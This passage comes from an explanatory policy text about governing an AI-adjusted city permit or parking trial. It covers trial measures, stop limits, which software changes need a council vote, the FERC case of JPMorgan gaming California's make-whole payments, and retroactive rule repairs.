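Virginia's review had no comparison group, so it could only compare the year before tolling with the year after. Parallel roads can't serve as a comparison group, because a toll may push drivers onto them. The George Washington Parkway, one such road, was 0.3 percent slower in the morning, but bridge repairs had closed a lane and lowered the speed limit there from June. The city should not compare a trial street with the one next to it, because the trial may also push drivers onto that street.

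The council should fix the measures before the trial starts, because an office that picks them afterwards can pick flattering ones. In New York, AP cites an MTA report that drivers' commutes became 23 percent faster, while Our Town Downtown's *Congestion Pricing Stays* gives the MTA's figure for traffic inside the zone as 4.6 percent. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

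The trial also needs limits that end it early if breached, such as a maximum average wait. These limits have to allow for ordinary variation. If waits on an unaffected street breach the limit by chance in 5 percent of months, a six-month trial has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶, if months are independent). Requiring breaches in two consecutive months cuts that to about 1 percent, but lets a real problem run for an extra month.

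Finally, the change has to be reversible. The simplest way to ensure this is to set an end date, after which the plain rule returns unless the council votes to keep the set-aside. The transport office should keep the old software working and sell no permit that outlasts the trial.

### Which changes need a new vote

Once software can adjust the rules, somebody has to decide which adjustments are routine. Four kinds should go back to the council:

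- *The objective.* If the office tells an AI system that used to keep bays available to raise revenue instead, the council has in effect approved a different rule, even if the prices stay in the old range at first.
- *The measured variables.* Before tolling, morning traffic on I-66 averaged 46.8 mph over the whole road but 41.4 mph on one congested stretch. Software aiming for 45 mph would see no problem with the first measure and raise the toll with the second.
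- *The set of participants.* Cars with two people used I-66 free at first. Since 5 December 2022 they have needed a third person to avoid the toll, according to Potomac Local News' *Final stretch I-66 E-ZPass Express Lanes opens* (2022). Virginia had settled this change in a compromise with its legislature in 2016. Without such a decision, an operator should not be able to make it alone.
- *Values outside the approved range.* The range should limit the total change as well as each step. A price that rises by 5 percent a quarter is 165 percent higher after five years.

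A new version of the AI system is harder to classify, because it may leave all four unchanged and still produce different prices. The checker can run the old and new versions on last year's data. If their prices differ by more than an amount the council has set, the new version needs a vote. Bug fixes and clearer wording can go ahead with a public notice, since sending everything to the council would overload it (see "Reviewing a proposal and deciding whether to approve it").

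### JPMorgan and California's electricity market

Rules can also fail without changing, because participants learn to find the gaps in them. In the best-documented example here, people wrote the rules and found the gaps without AI.

The California Independent System Operator runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Power plants submit bids a day ahead, software selects among them, and the selected plants normally earn the market price. If that price doesn't cover a plant's bid, the system operator pays the difference. This *make-whole payment* protects plants that bid in good faith.

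FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the federal energy regulator, describes how a JPMorgan subsidiary turned this protection into a source of income. It controlled two plants that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, when the market price averaged $30 to $35. The software rarely selected them, and they lost money. In September 2010, the traders changed their bids:

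1. *Bid high for the minimum output.* A plant can't run reliably below a certain level, and the rules allowed bids of up to twice the estimated cost for that first block of energy. JPMorgan bid about $90.
2. *Bid below zero for the rest.* For energy above the minimum it bid −$30, offering to pay the operator to take it. If a plant offers 91 megawatt-hours at $90 and, say, another 130 at −$30, the average is about $19, so the plant looks cheap.
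3. *Avoid producing the rest.* On the day itself, JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price. The operator's software then often told the plant to drop to its minimum output, and JPMorgan in effect paid another plant to supply the remainder.
4. *Collect the payment.* The operator paid the full $90 for the first block, and JPMorgan kept the market revenue for the same energy as well.

On 22 September 2010, one unit took in $71,962 at market prices and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. By March 2011 the two plants had received $34.6 million in such payments and made $27 million before rent. JPMorgan's traders gave executives a spreadsheet projecting profits of $1.5 to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked at every one of the bank's Californian plants.

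The operator spotted the bids in January 2011, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). When its market monitor asked the traders to explain the bids, the traders said they wanted the plants selected and did not mention make-whole payments. In March the operator asked FERC to change the rule. FERC agreed, and in this and the later cases it applied the new rule from the filing date or another early date, so that nobody could exploit the old rule while FERC was deciding.

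JPMorgan then gamed the market in other ways. From April, it bid −$30 for the last hours of one day and, once the software had accepted, $999 for the first two hours of the next. A plant can't stop instantly, so the operator had to buy energy at $999 while the plant slowed down, although the market price at that time of night was about $12. In 2012, after learning that the operator was about to call on a plant, JPMorgan raised the plant's price from under $50 to $1,000. FERC counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which began after its investigators started work. The two market operators needed five urgent rule changes.

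Some defences worked better. In Michigan, an employee of the operator manually stopped a bid that would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas. In February 2011, JPMorgan tried bids in the Midwest that alternated between low and high every hour, similar to a pattern it had used in California. The Midwestern software made no make-whole payments while a plant was changing its output, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day. California also had a rule that paid plants the market rate instead of their bid when the grid needed them for reliability. California's operator estimated that this rule prevented $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from JPMorgan's plants. The two payment rules removed the reward, whereas a ban on one bidding pattern leaves traders free to look for another (see "Finding unintended incentives").

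In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to California's electricity customers. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

The case can't show whether an AI system would have written better rules or found the gap sooner. But JPMorgan learned from how software applied the rules, so participants should be able to learn the same way when an AI writes them. Daily reports showed the traders which bids had succeeded, so they could test a strategy and usually predict the result. A city using AI-written rules should also monitor what each participant is paid, since the reasons participants give may leave out the one that matters. A trial may be too short to reveal a problem. The operator had been making these payments since at least April 2009, 17 months before JPMorgan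 began its strategy, so a one-year trial would have ended before the strategy appeared.

### Quick repairs and stable rules

Delay was expensive in California, where make-whole payments to the two plants averaged about $5 million a month. But when rules can change overnight, firms may bid and invest less, even if nobody is cheating. Suppose the firms think there is a 20 percent chance that the city will cancel a permit halfway through the season. A permit worth 10 is then worth only 9 to them, and if all four lower their bids in proportion, the city's busy-season revenue falls from 10 to 9. A small firm that would have bought a van because of the set-aside may decide not to.

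Applying a rule change retroactively is more unsettling still. In *Order Conditionally Granting Petition for Declaratory Order*, FERC (2013) let California's operator recalculate make-whole payments as far back as April 2009. The operator put the overpayments at $52 million. About $35 million had gone to JPMorgan and the rest to other generators, which may have thought they could keep the money.

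A general ban on manipulation reduces the pressure to patch rules in a hurry, because a regulator can punish a trick that no specific rule mentions. FERC defends its ban by arguing that no list of forbidden acts could be complete. But an honest bidder can't always tell in advance whether a clever bid will count as manipulation.

For the permit sale, it seems best to treat loopholes and prices differently. Firms plan around prices and the right to take part, so those should change only with notice, as in Singapore. A firm has a much weaker claim to keep a payment that nobody intended. The council could let the transport office immediately suspend such a payment, or return to the old rule, for up to 60 days. The office could not use this power to raise a price or exclude a firm, and the suspension would lapse unless the council confirmed it. During the 60 days, the checker would repeat the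 search for loopholes on the proposed repair.
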